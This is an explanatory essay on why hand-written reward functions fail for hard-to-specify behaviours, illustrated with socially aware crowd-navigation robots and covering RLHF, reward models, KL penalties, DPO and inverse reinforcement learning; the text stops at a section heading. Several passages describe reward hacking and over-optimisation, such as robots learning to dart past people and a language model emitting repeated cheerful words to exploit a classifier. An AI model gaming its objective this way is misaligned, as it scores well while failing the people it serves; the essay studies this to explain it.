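# Hard-to-enumerate behaviours and why a hand-written loss function misses them

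## Judging a behaviour and writing it down are different tasks

A loss function is a formula that scores a system's behaviour, and training adjusts the system to make that score as small as possible. People who train robots and game-players usually use a reward function instead, which is the same formula with the sign reversed, so training makes it as large as possible. Someone has to write this formula. That is easy in chess, because the rules determine who has won. It is hard for many ordinary behaviours, even though nearly anyone can look at an example and say whether it is acceptable. Researchers have increasingly responded by collecting people's judgements and training on those. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where reinforcement learning means training by trial and reward. Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook, the RLHF Book, that RLHF arose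 "primarily as a method to solve hard-to-specify problems".

A delivery robot crossing a busy station hall should reach the far side in reasonable time without darting in front of people. Anyone watching can tell when it darts, but writing a rule for this is harder. A first attempt might penalise the robot whenever it comes within a metre of a person. That rule punishes a robot standing quietly in a queue, and it misses one that shoots across someone's path a metre and a half away and makes them break stride. The rule therefore has to include speed and direction of travel. It also has to account for who is nearby, because a quick crossing four metres ahead of a man strolling with his phone is fine, but the same crossing ahead of a running child is not. If the man stops and waves the robot through, the answer changes again. Each of these fixes is sensible, but it takes only about a minute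 to think of another one the rule needs.

The policy is the trained system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation, which here means how the robot steers given its sensor readings. A hand-written loss (or reward) is one whose terms and weights a person chose and wrote out, like the one-metre rule. Distance to the nearest person is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what the designer wants, which is for people in the hall to walk undisturbed. Reward hacking means scoring well on the written objective while failing at what it was meant to capture. It can happen without ill intent, because training searches for high-scoring behaviour and some of that behaviour is obnoxious. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2022) lists this among the known problems of crowd robots with handcrafted rewards, which learn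 to collect reward through unnatural actions that make people uncomfortable.

### What a complete list would have to contain

Not darting in front of people is a hard-to-enumerate behaviour, meaning one that people can recognise when they see it but whose conditions and exceptions they cannot list in full. A typical attempt at the list is a weighted sum,

$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n,$$

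where each $f$ is a feature the robot can measure (progress towards the goal, say, or distance to the nearest pedestrian) and each $w$ sets how much that feature counts. To get the behaviour right this way, the designer needs every relevant feature, a correct weight for each, and some way of writing in the exceptions.

Even listing the features takes a lot of work. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) proposes eight principles for judging such robots: safety, comfort, legibility (whether people can read what the robot is about to do), politeness, social competency, understanding of other agents, proactivity, and responding appropriately to context. Each principle still has to be broken down into features. Comfort alone includes keeping a distance, not cutting people off and moving naturally, while unsuitable speed, jitter and unexpected head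 movements count against it. The principles also overlap, since a more legible robot may be safer and more comfortable to be near, so a designer who scores them separately will count some things twice. The last principle leaves the list open, because the robot's behaviour must also fit further conditions that the principle doesn't specify.

Weights are also hard to choose. If the penalty for a second of delay is one point, the designer has to decide how many points to assign to startling a pedestrian. People make this trade-off when they walk through stations, but they don't have a number in mind, and there is no particular reason why the same number should suit both a rush-hour crowd and a hospital corridor.

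Exceptions also make a behaviour hard to write down. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) models how pedestrians walk around a robot, using a reward function with a term for the behaviour at issue, cutting in front. The term is a neat formula, a bell-shaped penalty placed just ahead of the robot and turned to match its heading. Yet the paper also observes that people avoid cutting in front especially when they think the robot has priority. The right answer can therefore differ between two cases with identical geometry, depending on who believes they have right of way. Such exceptions also multiply. If each of the eight principles were either satisfied or not in a given moment, there would be 256 combinations to rank, and real features come in degrees.

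A hand-written reward can be good enough for ordinary use without covering every behaviour, and plenty of robots run on short ones. But a learned policy depends on its reward more heavily than a person depends on a rule of thumb. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of the field, says the robot's performance depends on how well the reward function captures "all the scenarios" it will meet, and *SPLC* (2026) reports that it is often hard to quantify broad social norms in handcrafted rewards. A person following a slightly wrong rule will usually notice when it gives a silly result, but an optimiser has only the formula, so whatever the formula omits can get worse if that raises the score. Theorems on incomplete objectives make this precise.

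Why should people be able to judge what they cannot write down? Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, called knowledge of this kind tacit. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, wrote, and his first examples were riding a bicycle and swimming: a person can do either while having no idea, or a quite wrong idea, of how they stay up. Recognition works the same way. Any description of a friend's face fits millions of strangers, and yet one picks the friend out at a glance. Polanyi mentions that the British police assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial characteristics, and that the resulting picture could still only serve as one clue among others. (The more familiar wording, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his book *The Tacit Dimension*.)

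Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, but he thought they remain incomplete, because a pupil who has learned all the fragments must still discover the knack of combining them. His claim is about what people can put into words, so it leaves open whether a formula for darting exists. A neural network that reliably recognised darting would in a sense be such a formula, though nobody would have written it. Polanyi also thought that a teacher passes on such knowledge by pointing at instances, and that the pupil has to work out the rest by their own effort. Training on judgements is fairly similar.

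### Four ways to tell a system what is wanted

A designer can write a formula, give demonstrations, make comparisons or write instructions in ordinary language. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit all of these into one framework, along with less deliberate signals such as switching the robot off in a panic. They treat whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with how good it really is. The kinds of signal differ in which options are available and in how each option translates into robot behaviour.

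On this account, a formula is weaker evidence of what its designer wants than it looks. Her choosing it suggests that it produces better behaviour than the other formulas she might have written, but it doesn't follow that the formula is correct in a station hall she never thought about. Ordinary training optimises the formula as though it were everything she wanted.

A demonstration is an example of the wanted behaviour performed by a person. Someone might steer the robot across the hall by remote control a few dozen times. Demonstrations carry a lot of information, since the person has implicitly preferred this path to every other path they could have taken. But the learner never sees those other paths and has to assume what they were. If the joystick was too clumsy for a smoother path, the learner may wrongly conclude that the person did not want one. Some behaviours are impossible for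 a person to demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Its goal was a method for tasks where people can only "recognize" the desired behaviour.

With comparisons, the person sees two attempts and says which is better. Both options are explicit, so the learner doesn't have to infer them, but each answer provides little information. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world containing a rug and a goal. If two paths reach the goal and a person prefers the one around the rug to the one across it, the learner can rule out every reward function in which walking on the rug is good, but it learns nothing about the goal. A single demonstration in the same world rules out more, including the reward functions in which reaching the goal is bad. Comparisons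 make up for this by taking little effort and requiring only the ability to judge behaviour, which the person certainly has.

An instruction written in words instead of a formula, such as "Do not go over the water" (an example from Jeon and colleagues), can describe a range of behaviours, and the reader has to work out which was meant. Instructions therefore work well between people who already share most of the relevant judgement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained language models on people's choices between texts and gave the raters written instructions for each task. The instructions for summaries begin by saying that a summary is good if it is useful and "a good summary in general", which doesn't define what makes a summary good. For the stylistic tasks, the researchers acknowledge that the instructions "do not completely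 define the task", and the raters had to learn the rest from about fifty comparisons that the researchers had labelled themselves.

### Training on comparisons, step by step

Preference-based tuning trains a policy on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Its standard form is RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy.

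Raters compare behaviours in pairs. For moving systems, each pair usually consists of two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, which included teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, raters watched two clips of one to two seconds each and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. For language models, the pair consists of two responses to the same prompt.

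Ziegler and colleagues tried asking raters for marks out of ten, which would seem to give more information per answer than a choice between options. But two good raters often used the scale differently, and scores drifted as the policy changed and the raters got used to the new standard. Choices between options avoid both problems but are still noisy. When the researchers picked the best of four texts from the same model, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People can therefore recognise bad behaviour much more reliably when a robot cuts off a child than they can pick the better of two similar paragraphs.

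Next comes the reward model, a network trained to predict those judgements, which then scores new behaviour. It assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, and the clip's total is the sum. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two totals into the probability that a person prefers one clip to the other. If the totals are $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

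Suppose the reward model gives one crossing of the hall a total of 1.2 and another 0.2. Then $e^{1.2}$ is about 3.32 and $e^{0.2}$ about 1.22. Dividing 3.32 by their sum, 4.54, gives about 0.73, so the model predicts that roughly 73 people in 100 would prefer the first crossing. Totals of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the gap between the totals. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of three gives about 0.95. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, estimating who will win from the difference in the two players' points.

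At the start of training the network's totals are arbitrary and its predictions poor. Training corrects them with a cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

$$-\log P(\text{the choice the person made}).$$

In the example, if the person preferred the first crossing, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If they preferred the second, it is $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, and training pushes the two totals towards the opposite order. A tie counts as half for each answer, so the loss is smallest when the totals are equal. After a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, the network's scores roughly match people's choices. The network also has to learn which moments affected those choices, because a rater judges the whole clip and never identifies the swerve near the end as the problem.

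People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 0.73 to about 0.71. The adjustment matters more when one option is clearly better. Without it, the formula gives a wrong answer on such a pair a probability close to zero, and a single careless click could change the scores a lot.

With a reward model in place, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to produce behaviour that the model scores highly. This saves human time, since a policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice and nobody can watch all of it. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. But the model is trained only on the kinds of behaviour that people have compared, so its scores become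 unreliable when the policy changes and starts behaving in ways nobody has rated. Christiano and colleagues kept sending new clips to the raters during training and found that this stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

For policies that start out fairly competent, such as a language model that already writes fluent text, there is a second safeguard. Training subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the version of Ziegler and colleagues, a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns

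$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy as it started, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and so the term goes by the name of KL penalty. If training has made some response four times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with $\beta$ at 0.1, the value the paper used for news summaries, the response loses about 0.14 of its reward. A response whose probability has not changed loses nothing.

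The KL penalty keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are still reliable, and it preserves some variety in the output. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages of fiction in ways that would score well on a sentiment classifier, a network that had learned to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. Without the penalty, the policy stopped writing normal English and produced strings of cheerful words, such as "easily easily easily", which the classifier scored very highly. This is an example of over-optimisation, which means pushing a policy so far towards a learned or written score that real quality falls while the score still rises. Robotics researchers have adapted the penalty. *CHOP* (2026) tunes a navigation policy against a frozen preference model and penalises the distance between the tuned policy's path points and the original policy's.

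How much KL penalty is needed depends on how far one can trust the reward. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of his course that several 2026 recipes for training tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the penalty altogether. He explains that this is partly because much current training takes its reward from a program that can verify the answer, and such rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than a reward model is. The case for keeping a model close to its starting point is much stronger when the score is only a network's guess at what people would say.

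Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets from the comparisons to the policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective just described, reward minus KL penalty, whose best possible policy has a known form: take the starting policy, multiply the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, this says that the reward of a response equals $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The leftover term is very expensive to compute, which would normally be the end of the matter. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the term cancels. One can then put the policy's own log ratios where the reward model's scores used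 to be and minimise

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h_w - h_l)}}, \qquad h = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

with $h_w$ for the response the person preferred and $h_l$ for the other. Each step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the policy currently has the pair in the wrong order. There is no reinforcement learning loop and no sampling of new responses during training, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint is still there, implicitly, through the frozen reference policy. On models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the usual pipeline for controlling sentiment, summarising and holding single-turn dialogue.

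### The loss that people still write

These methods still use hand-written losses, such as the cross-entropy loss and the DPO loss. The station-hall reward was written in terms of pedestrians, distances and speeds, and it was wrong wherever it left one of these out. The cross-entropy loss instead measures how well a network's scores agree with the choices people made, so the same formula works for crossings, backflips and paragraphs. A designer who has never thought of the man with the phone can still get a robot that treats him properly, provided that raters saw similar crossings and objected to the bad ones.

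The designer now chooses the judges, the clips they see, the question they answer and the size of $\beta$. The learned reward is still a proxy, but for what people approve of when they look at a clip, which can differ from what is good. Casper and colleagues claim only that the method can mitigate reward hacking relative to hand-specified proxies.

The parts that people still write can also contain ordinary bugs. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to produce positive, happy text, a change to their code flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Because both flipped, the output stayed fluent, but the model was now rewarded for text that raters would mark down. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run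 had finished.

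## A robot crossing a crowd: what the hand-written reward leaves out

Researchers who train robots to move through crowds have long used a very short reward function. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* sets it out in four lines, where $d$ is the distance from the robot to a person:

$$R = \begin{cases} -0.25 & \text{if the robot collides with someone} \\ -0.1 + d/2 & \text{otherwise, if } d < 0.2 \text{ m} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise, if the robot reaches its goal} \\ 0 & \text{in all other cases.} \end{cases}$$

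Here $d$ has to mean the gap between the robot's body and the person's, because they would already have collided if their centres were 0.2 m apart. The penalty for closeness is 0.1 when the gap is almost zero, falls to 0.05 at 0.1 m, and disappears at 0.2 m. Beyond 0.2 m, everything except reaching the goal scores zero.

The reward is zero both for a robot that crosses 0.25 m in front of a walker, making them brake or swerve, and for one that crosses 0.25 m behind, which the walker may never notice. At 0.1 m, both crossings get the same penalty of 0.05. Speed doesn't change the score either. A robot that passes between two people who are talking, with 0.3 m to spare on each side, gets no penalty, although *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* lists staying out of other people's conversations among the norms for such robots.

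### When darting pays

The formula can favour a dart over a polite wait even when the dart comes inside the 0.2 m band. Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards, so that they count for less the later they arrive. If the discount is 0.9 per second, the total that training maximises (the return) is

$$G = \sum_t 0.9^{\,t} R_t,$$

with $t$ in seconds. Suppose a walker is about to cross the robot's route. The robot can dart past with a gap of 0.1 m for a single step at second 4 and reach its goal at second 8, or it can let the walker go first and arrive at second 10. The times are invented, but they are plausible for a short crossing.

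| What the robot does | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts in 0.25 m ahead, arrives at second 8 | $0.9^8$ | 0.43 |
| Darts past at 0.1 m, arrives at second 8 | $0.9^8 - 0.05 \times 0.9^4$ | 0.40 |
| Almost brushes the walker, arrives at second 8 | $0.9^8 - 0.1 \times 0.9^4$ | 0.36 |
| Waits, arrives at second 10 | $0.9^{10}$ | 0.35 |

Waiting has the lowest return of the options, and with these numbers the dart at 0.1 m has a higher return whenever waiting would take more than about three quarters of a second. Even if a collision at second 4 would end the run, the dart still has the higher expected return as long as the chance of colliding is below about 9%.

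A designer who notices this can raise the penalty. In the example, the robot would wait only if the penalty at 0.1 m rose from 0.05 to about 0.125. In a thicker crowd, where waiting might mean arriving at second 12, the penalty would have to be about 0.23, which is almost the formula's penalty for hitting someone. The dart would startle the walker no more than before. The penalty needed to produce good behaviour depends on how long the robot would have to wait, which is unrelated to how unpleasant the dart is. Raising the penalty also does nothing about the robot that cuts in at 0.25 m.

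### Terms for side, path and distance

A natural fix is to add a term for the side on which the robot passes. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier planner by Kirby and colleagues that places a larger penalty on one side of each person than on the other. The robot then keeps to the customary side, which is the left in Japan and the right in many other places. This works for head-on meetings in a corridor, but in a station hall people come from every angle, and a robot can pass someone on the correct side and still cut them off.

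A more general fix penalises the robot for entering space that a person is about to walk into. Trautman, Ma and colleagues describe an example in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Ziebart and colleagues used a large set of recorded walks to learn how pedestrians choose their routes, and their robot then planned a path that disturbed the predicted routes as little as possible. This penalty distinguishes passing in front of a walker from passing behind, because only the floor ahead is on the predicted route. However, it relies on predicting people's routes, and people adjust those routes to the robot, so the planner is partly trying to predict reactions to its own plan.

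The designer could also use a time instead of a distance. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, divide the gap between robot and pedestrian by the speed at which the gap is shrinking. For someone walking at 1.5 m/s towards a robot 1.5 m dead ahead, the result is one second. A robot behind the walker counts as no threat, because the gap is growing. But when the robot is dead ahead and moving sideways, its own speed has no component along the line between them, so the result at that moment is one second whether the robot is creeping or racing across. This term therefore also misses something about darting.

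The crudest fix is to make the robot keep farther away from people, but a crowded floor soon has too little room for this. In a crowd of one person per square metre, a keep-out circle of 0.6 m radius around each person covers about 1.13 m², more than the 1 m² of floor available per person. The circles overlap, so some floor stays free, but it tends to be in separate pockets with no path between them.

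### The robot that freezes

Above some level of crowding, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Trautman and colleagues studied it in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a wheeled robot had to cross six metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, among five to thirty unscripted people. Patrons hardly noticed the robot at first, so the researchers built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat. Over about three months they completed 488 runs, divided among four planners and human operators using a remote control.

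One planner predicted where each person would go as though the robot were not there, then looked for a quick and safe path around the predicted paths. Another predicted the paths of the people and the robot together. It multiplied the probability of each combination of paths by a factor that falls when any two paths come close, so the likely combinations were ones in which everyone, including the robot, gave way a little. The robot then followed its path in the most likely combination. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, at which point an operator stopped the robot.

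The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, and the cooperative one in 19% of 108. A simpler cooperative planner, which assumed each person had a single known destination, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs. So most of the improvement came from modelling cooperation, and only a little from better guesses about where people were heading. The non-cooperative robot found so few safe paths through the crowd that it tended to creep along the walls, where its steering wasn't precise enough to avoid hitting them.

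Another planner drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed that looked safe. By design it was never unsafe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin out.

Keep-out circles make a robot freeze sooner by adding distance, but these results point to the underlying mistake of treating people as moving obstacles who will not make room. The evidence is limited because an operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the crowd, and because every planner failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre. Still, the gap between 63% and 19% is large, and human operators steered through the same cafeteria without an emergency stop.

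### Letting everyone else do the avoiding

If people reliably make room for a robot, the reward has to limit how much room it takes, and the standard crowd reward doesn't. When pedestrians in the simulator always step aside in time, a robot that drives straight at its goal gets the full reward early and incurs no penalty, however many people had to get out of its way.

Jafari and colleagues tuned their own controllers in simulation by adding a score for pedestrian comfort to a score for the robot's speed and searching for the settings with the highest total. Some settings with high totals were lopsided. In their example, the robot heads for its destination at top speed and leaves the pedestrian to avoid it. They excluded such settings by requiring minimum scores of 0.65 for comfort and 0.4 for speed. This is a reasonable fix, but it adds two more numbers that someone had to choose.

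In *L2B*, Nishimura and Yonetani (2020) gave the robot a beeper. Pedestrians in their simulation move away from a beeping robot, so a robot rewarded only for arriving has an incentive to beep all the way across. They therefore penalised beeping when people were within range and, more heavily, getting too close to someone. They compared the result with SARL, an earlier crowd-navigation method in which the robot can only go around people. With 20 simulated pedestrians, SARL reached the goal in 70% of runs, collided in 18% and ran out of time in 12%. The beeping robot reached the goal in 91%, collided in 9% and never ran out of time.

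The beeper compares less well in thinner crowds. With 15 pedestrians, it cut time-outs from 16% to almost nothing, but collisions rose from 6% to 12%. With 10 pedestrians, collisions rose from 5% to 9%. The formula also never applies the penalties for beeping and for closeness at the same time, so a robot that beeps while crowding someone is penalised only for the beep. The simulated pedestrians can't be annoyed. They change direction according to a model of how people move when they feel threatened, and the score has no term for annoyance.

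A designer can keep the robot from learning to push people aside by training it among simulated pedestrians who ignore it and never give way. But then the robot also can't learn that real people do give way. The planner that crept along the cafeteria walls had the same flaw.

### Why a ban on crossing in front is also wrong

Replacing fine adjustments with a ban on crossing in front of anyone would hold the robot to a rule that people don't follow themselves. In *Iterative Human-Aware Mobile Robot Navigation*, Lo, Fernandez and Stone (2017) had participants walk between points in an atrium while a robot followed fixed routes that could bring them into collision. Participants either slowed down and let the robot go first, or sped up and passed in front of it. Speeding up was common even though slowing down gives the shorter path. Drawing on earlier work on crossing, Lo and colleagues suggest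 that people do this because passing in front keeps them visible to the other party. Their model of pedestrians therefore includes a cost for being out of sight, which favours the crossings that a ban would forbid.

The researchers also informally sorted the participants into cautious people who kept away from the robot, people who assumed it would always give way, people who signalled their intentions and changed plan if the robot did something unexpected, and people who went well out of their way to get past it first. A crossing that one of them finds considerate might baffle another. This was a preliminary study with six participants, and it shows how people behave towards robots, who may not accept the same behaviour from a robot. Still, it casts doubt on a flat ban on crossing in front of people, which might also leave a robot unable to get through a steady stream of pedestrians.

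### Checking the formulas against people's ratings

The omissions so far come from reasoning about particular cases. Three recent studies measure, in different ways, how closely the usual quantities match what people think.

Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, recorded a wheeled robot and walking people in a laboratory. They ran each of eight scenarios three times, including overtaking someone, crossing a group and turning a narrow corner. For each of the 24 runs, they computed eleven standard metrics, including time to goal, path length, average speed, distance to the nearest person and the share of time spent in people's intimate or personal space. Then 70 people watched top-down animations of the runs and rated the robot from 1 to 5 for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and how far ahead it avoided people.

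The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the runs into two groups, first by the ratings and then by the metrics, and checked whether the groups matched. Their agreement score is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match only by chance. With all eleven metrics, the score was −0.04. They then tried all 2,047 possible subsets of the metrics, and the best one scored 0.54. It combined average speed, distance to the nearest person, time in intimate space, time in personal space, and a measure of how strongly the robot and the pedestrians push each other off course.

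The 0.54 is probably too high, because the best of 2,047 combinations tried on 24 runs will fit partly by luck, and the study did not test it on new runs. The −0.04 is more informative, because people's ratings differed among the three runs of every scenario at a statistically significant level, so they were not just noise. Smoothness was especially hard to capture. The researchers expected the total amount of turning to reflect it, but only time to goal correlated with it sufficiently.

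Smoothness also comes up in an experiment by Jafari and colleagues, in which 32 volunteers walked towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide and rated each encounter. In some of the 480 trials the robot steered itself, and in others a trained operator steered it remotely at a fixed speed, though the volunteers believed it was always autonomous. The more considerate of the two autonomous controllers used the time-to-collision term. Compared with the operator at 1.4 m/s, it drove more slowly, left more time before a possible collision and kept about the same minimum distance, roughly a metre. Although it did at least as well on all three measures, the volunteers felt more comfortable when the operator was steering.

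The difference in comfort was only just significant (p = 0.05) and is based on the 16 people who tried both. The difference in smoothness was much clearer, with a median rating of 5 out of 5 for the operator and 4 for the controller. Jafari and colleagues think smoothness probably explains the comfort result, but say nobody yet knows which features of a movement make walkers call it smooth. The operators produced smooth movement without knowing this, but a designer would need to know it to write a smoothness term.

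People's ratings also depend on their viewpoint. Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Point of View*, showed 24 people in virtual reality the same robot paths from overhead and from the positions of the walkers nearest to and farthest from the robot. The robot passed 0.95 m from the nearest walker and about 2.5 m from the farthest. People rated it as significantly more disturbing from the nearest walker's position than from overhead (p = 0.036), but their ratings of how sociable it seemed did not differ significantly between those two views. The effect on disturbance was modest, with average scores below 3 on a seven-point scale, but it matters when interpreting other studies. Trepella and colleagues' raters watched from overhead, the view from which people in *Point of View* found the robot less disturbing.

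In this experiment, two of the paths had the same minimum distance to the nearest walker, 0.95 m, but the robot changed lane earlier on one of them. Judging from the nearest walker's position, people rated the earlier lane change more sociable, with an average of 3.50 against 3.15. A term for minimum distance gives the two paths the same score, and the standard reward gives both zero because 0.95 m is far outside its 0.2 m band.

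A nod of the robot's head had a larger effect, raising the sociability score from 3.50 to 4.48 in the near view, but it did not significantly change how disturbing people found the robot. The robot also slowed to 60% of its normal speed while nodding, so the slowing may explain part of the increase. The standard reward has no term for a nod and would count the slowing only as a delay.

### What explicit terms are good for

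None of this means that designers should stop writing terms by hand. Shiba and colleagues, who were preparing a delivery robot for apartment buildings in Japan, wrote a simple rule on purpose, so that the robot would behave consistently and predictably. When it detects someone coming towards it within 8 m, it moves from the middle of the hallway to the left. The rule takes the form of an extra cost in the robot's route planner,

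$$c = 0.5 - 0.5\,(\mathbf{v} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{d}}),$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is an arrow along the lane, with a length of at most one, and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the direction in which the robot would move. With a full-length arrow, moving along the lane costs nothing, moving straight across it costs 0.5, and moving against it costs 1. When nobody is coming, the planner switches the term off.

In a test with 42 company employees, people rated the lane-changing robot as safer and smoother in a straight hallway than robots that held their speed, slowed down or stopped when a person was near. They also rated it as more polite than the robots that held their speed or slowed down. The lane-changing robot also ended up closer to the wall, which left people more room and may have affected the ratings. At blind corners, where the robot could not see anyone 8 m away, no behaviour was clearly better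 than the others, and people disagreed about which they preferred.

The 8 m figure came from people's judgements. In a pilot study with ten participants, a lane change at 6 m felt uncomfortably close, and some found one at 10 m confusing. The designers could recognise the right distance only after watching people react, but they could then write it down. This seems to work when the situation is narrow enough, as when two parties in a corridor share a custom about which side to take.

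Anyone can also inspect a written term. A reader can find the flaws in the standard crowd reward by reading four lines and doing some arithmetic, before any robot has moved. Finding the same flaws in a reward model would require searching through many examples.

Explicit formulas also make some guarantees possible. Jafari and colleagues prove that their controllers keep quantities such as the robot's speed within bounds, provided that pedestrians' reactions stay within certain limits. They point out that standard learned policies have no explicit structure from which to derive such a proof. The guarantee is modest, since a robot can keep its speed within bounds and still startle people. But unlike good ratings, it covers situations that nobody tested.

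Designers can combine the two approaches by adding a safety shield, a separate check that overrides a learned policy's action if it would break a written limit. They still have to decide how tight the limit should be. The cafeteria planner that drove only when it was safe never put anyone at risk, but it did not move in a dense crowd.

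## The crowd robot trained from human judgements

Long before roboticists tried comparisons, they used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to avoid writing the crowd reward by hand. They recorded people walking and inferred a reward under which those walks would score well. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that scores well.

### Inferring a reward from people's paths

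Henry, Vollmer and colleagues (2010), in *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments*, assumed that every path has a cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as the distance walked and the density of the crowd. They also assumed that people take cheaper paths exponentially more often:

$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{-\theta \cdot f}}{Z}.$$

Here $f$ lists the path's total for each feature, $\theta$ lists the weights, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training compares the feature totals on the recorded paths with the totals the current weights predict, and adjusts the weights until the two match.

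Suppose a walker can cross a hall by a 10 m route that squeezes past somebody or a 12 m route that doesn't, and the weights start at 0.5 per metre and zero per squeeze. The routes then have penalties of 5 and 6, so the model predicts that people will squeeze past about 73% of the time. If they do so in only 20% of the recordings, training has to raise the weight on squeezing. With the weight on distance held fixed, the prediction matches the recordings when the weight on squeezing is about 2.4, equivalent to 4.8 m of extra walking, and no designer has to choose that value.

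Henry and colleagues still had to choose the features, though. They used crowd density, sorted into four bins; the speed and direction of nearby people relative to the robot's heading, sorted into twelve; and distance travelled. From these the planner learned to penalise moving in other directions more than moving with the flow. But suppose the robot crosses a walker's path at right angles, either just ahead of them or just behind. The angle is the same and the density is about the same, so both crossings fall into the same bins and get the same penalty, however many recordings of considerate people the planner learns from.

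The recordings came from a crowd simulator whose pedestrians follow a cost function, so IRL was partly recovering something programmers had already written. In six test runs, the learned planner's path deviated from a simulated pedestrian's path about a third less than the shortest route did. Henry and colleagues left real crowds for future work.

Real people also make either-or choices. If half of them pass an oncoming walker on the left and half on the right, a model that averages their paths will send the robot straight at the walker. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016) therefore modelled the choice of side separately from the natural variation in how people walk.

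A neural network can do some of the work of choosing features. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a network an overhead image of a simulated room, the past paths of the robot and one person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. The network then produced a reward for every point on the floor. The robot had to get through a narrow doorway while the person came the other way and never backed off. The researchers started with 15 demonstrations and added variants with slightly different starting points. From these, the robot learned to stand aside, wait and then go through, although nobody had written a rule about deadlock.

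The trained robot succeeded about 92% of the time on 13 new versions of the scene, with five runs of each. A robot with a written rule, which returned to its starting position whenever it got stuck, succeeded about 82% of the time. That position was sometimes in the person's way. The rule also delayed the person about 20 seconds longer in the scenes where the two could block each other. This is a good result for learning from examples, but it covers one doorway and one person, and a conventional collision-avoidance program still steered the robot along the learned path. Kathuria and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends heavily on good demonstrations, and that what makes one good is hard to quantify.

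Demonstrations can take a lot of work to collect if someone has to steer the robot each time. Recordings of ordinary pedestrians take less, and *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, by Fahad, Chen and Guo, uses a large open dataset of them. But the walkers in the atrium study by Lo and colleagues often sped up to pass in front, and a robot that copied them would dart too. Good demonstrations also contain very few mistakes, and *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* warns that a robot trained without examples of collisions may learn about comfort but neglect safety.

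### Fifteen hundred comparisons

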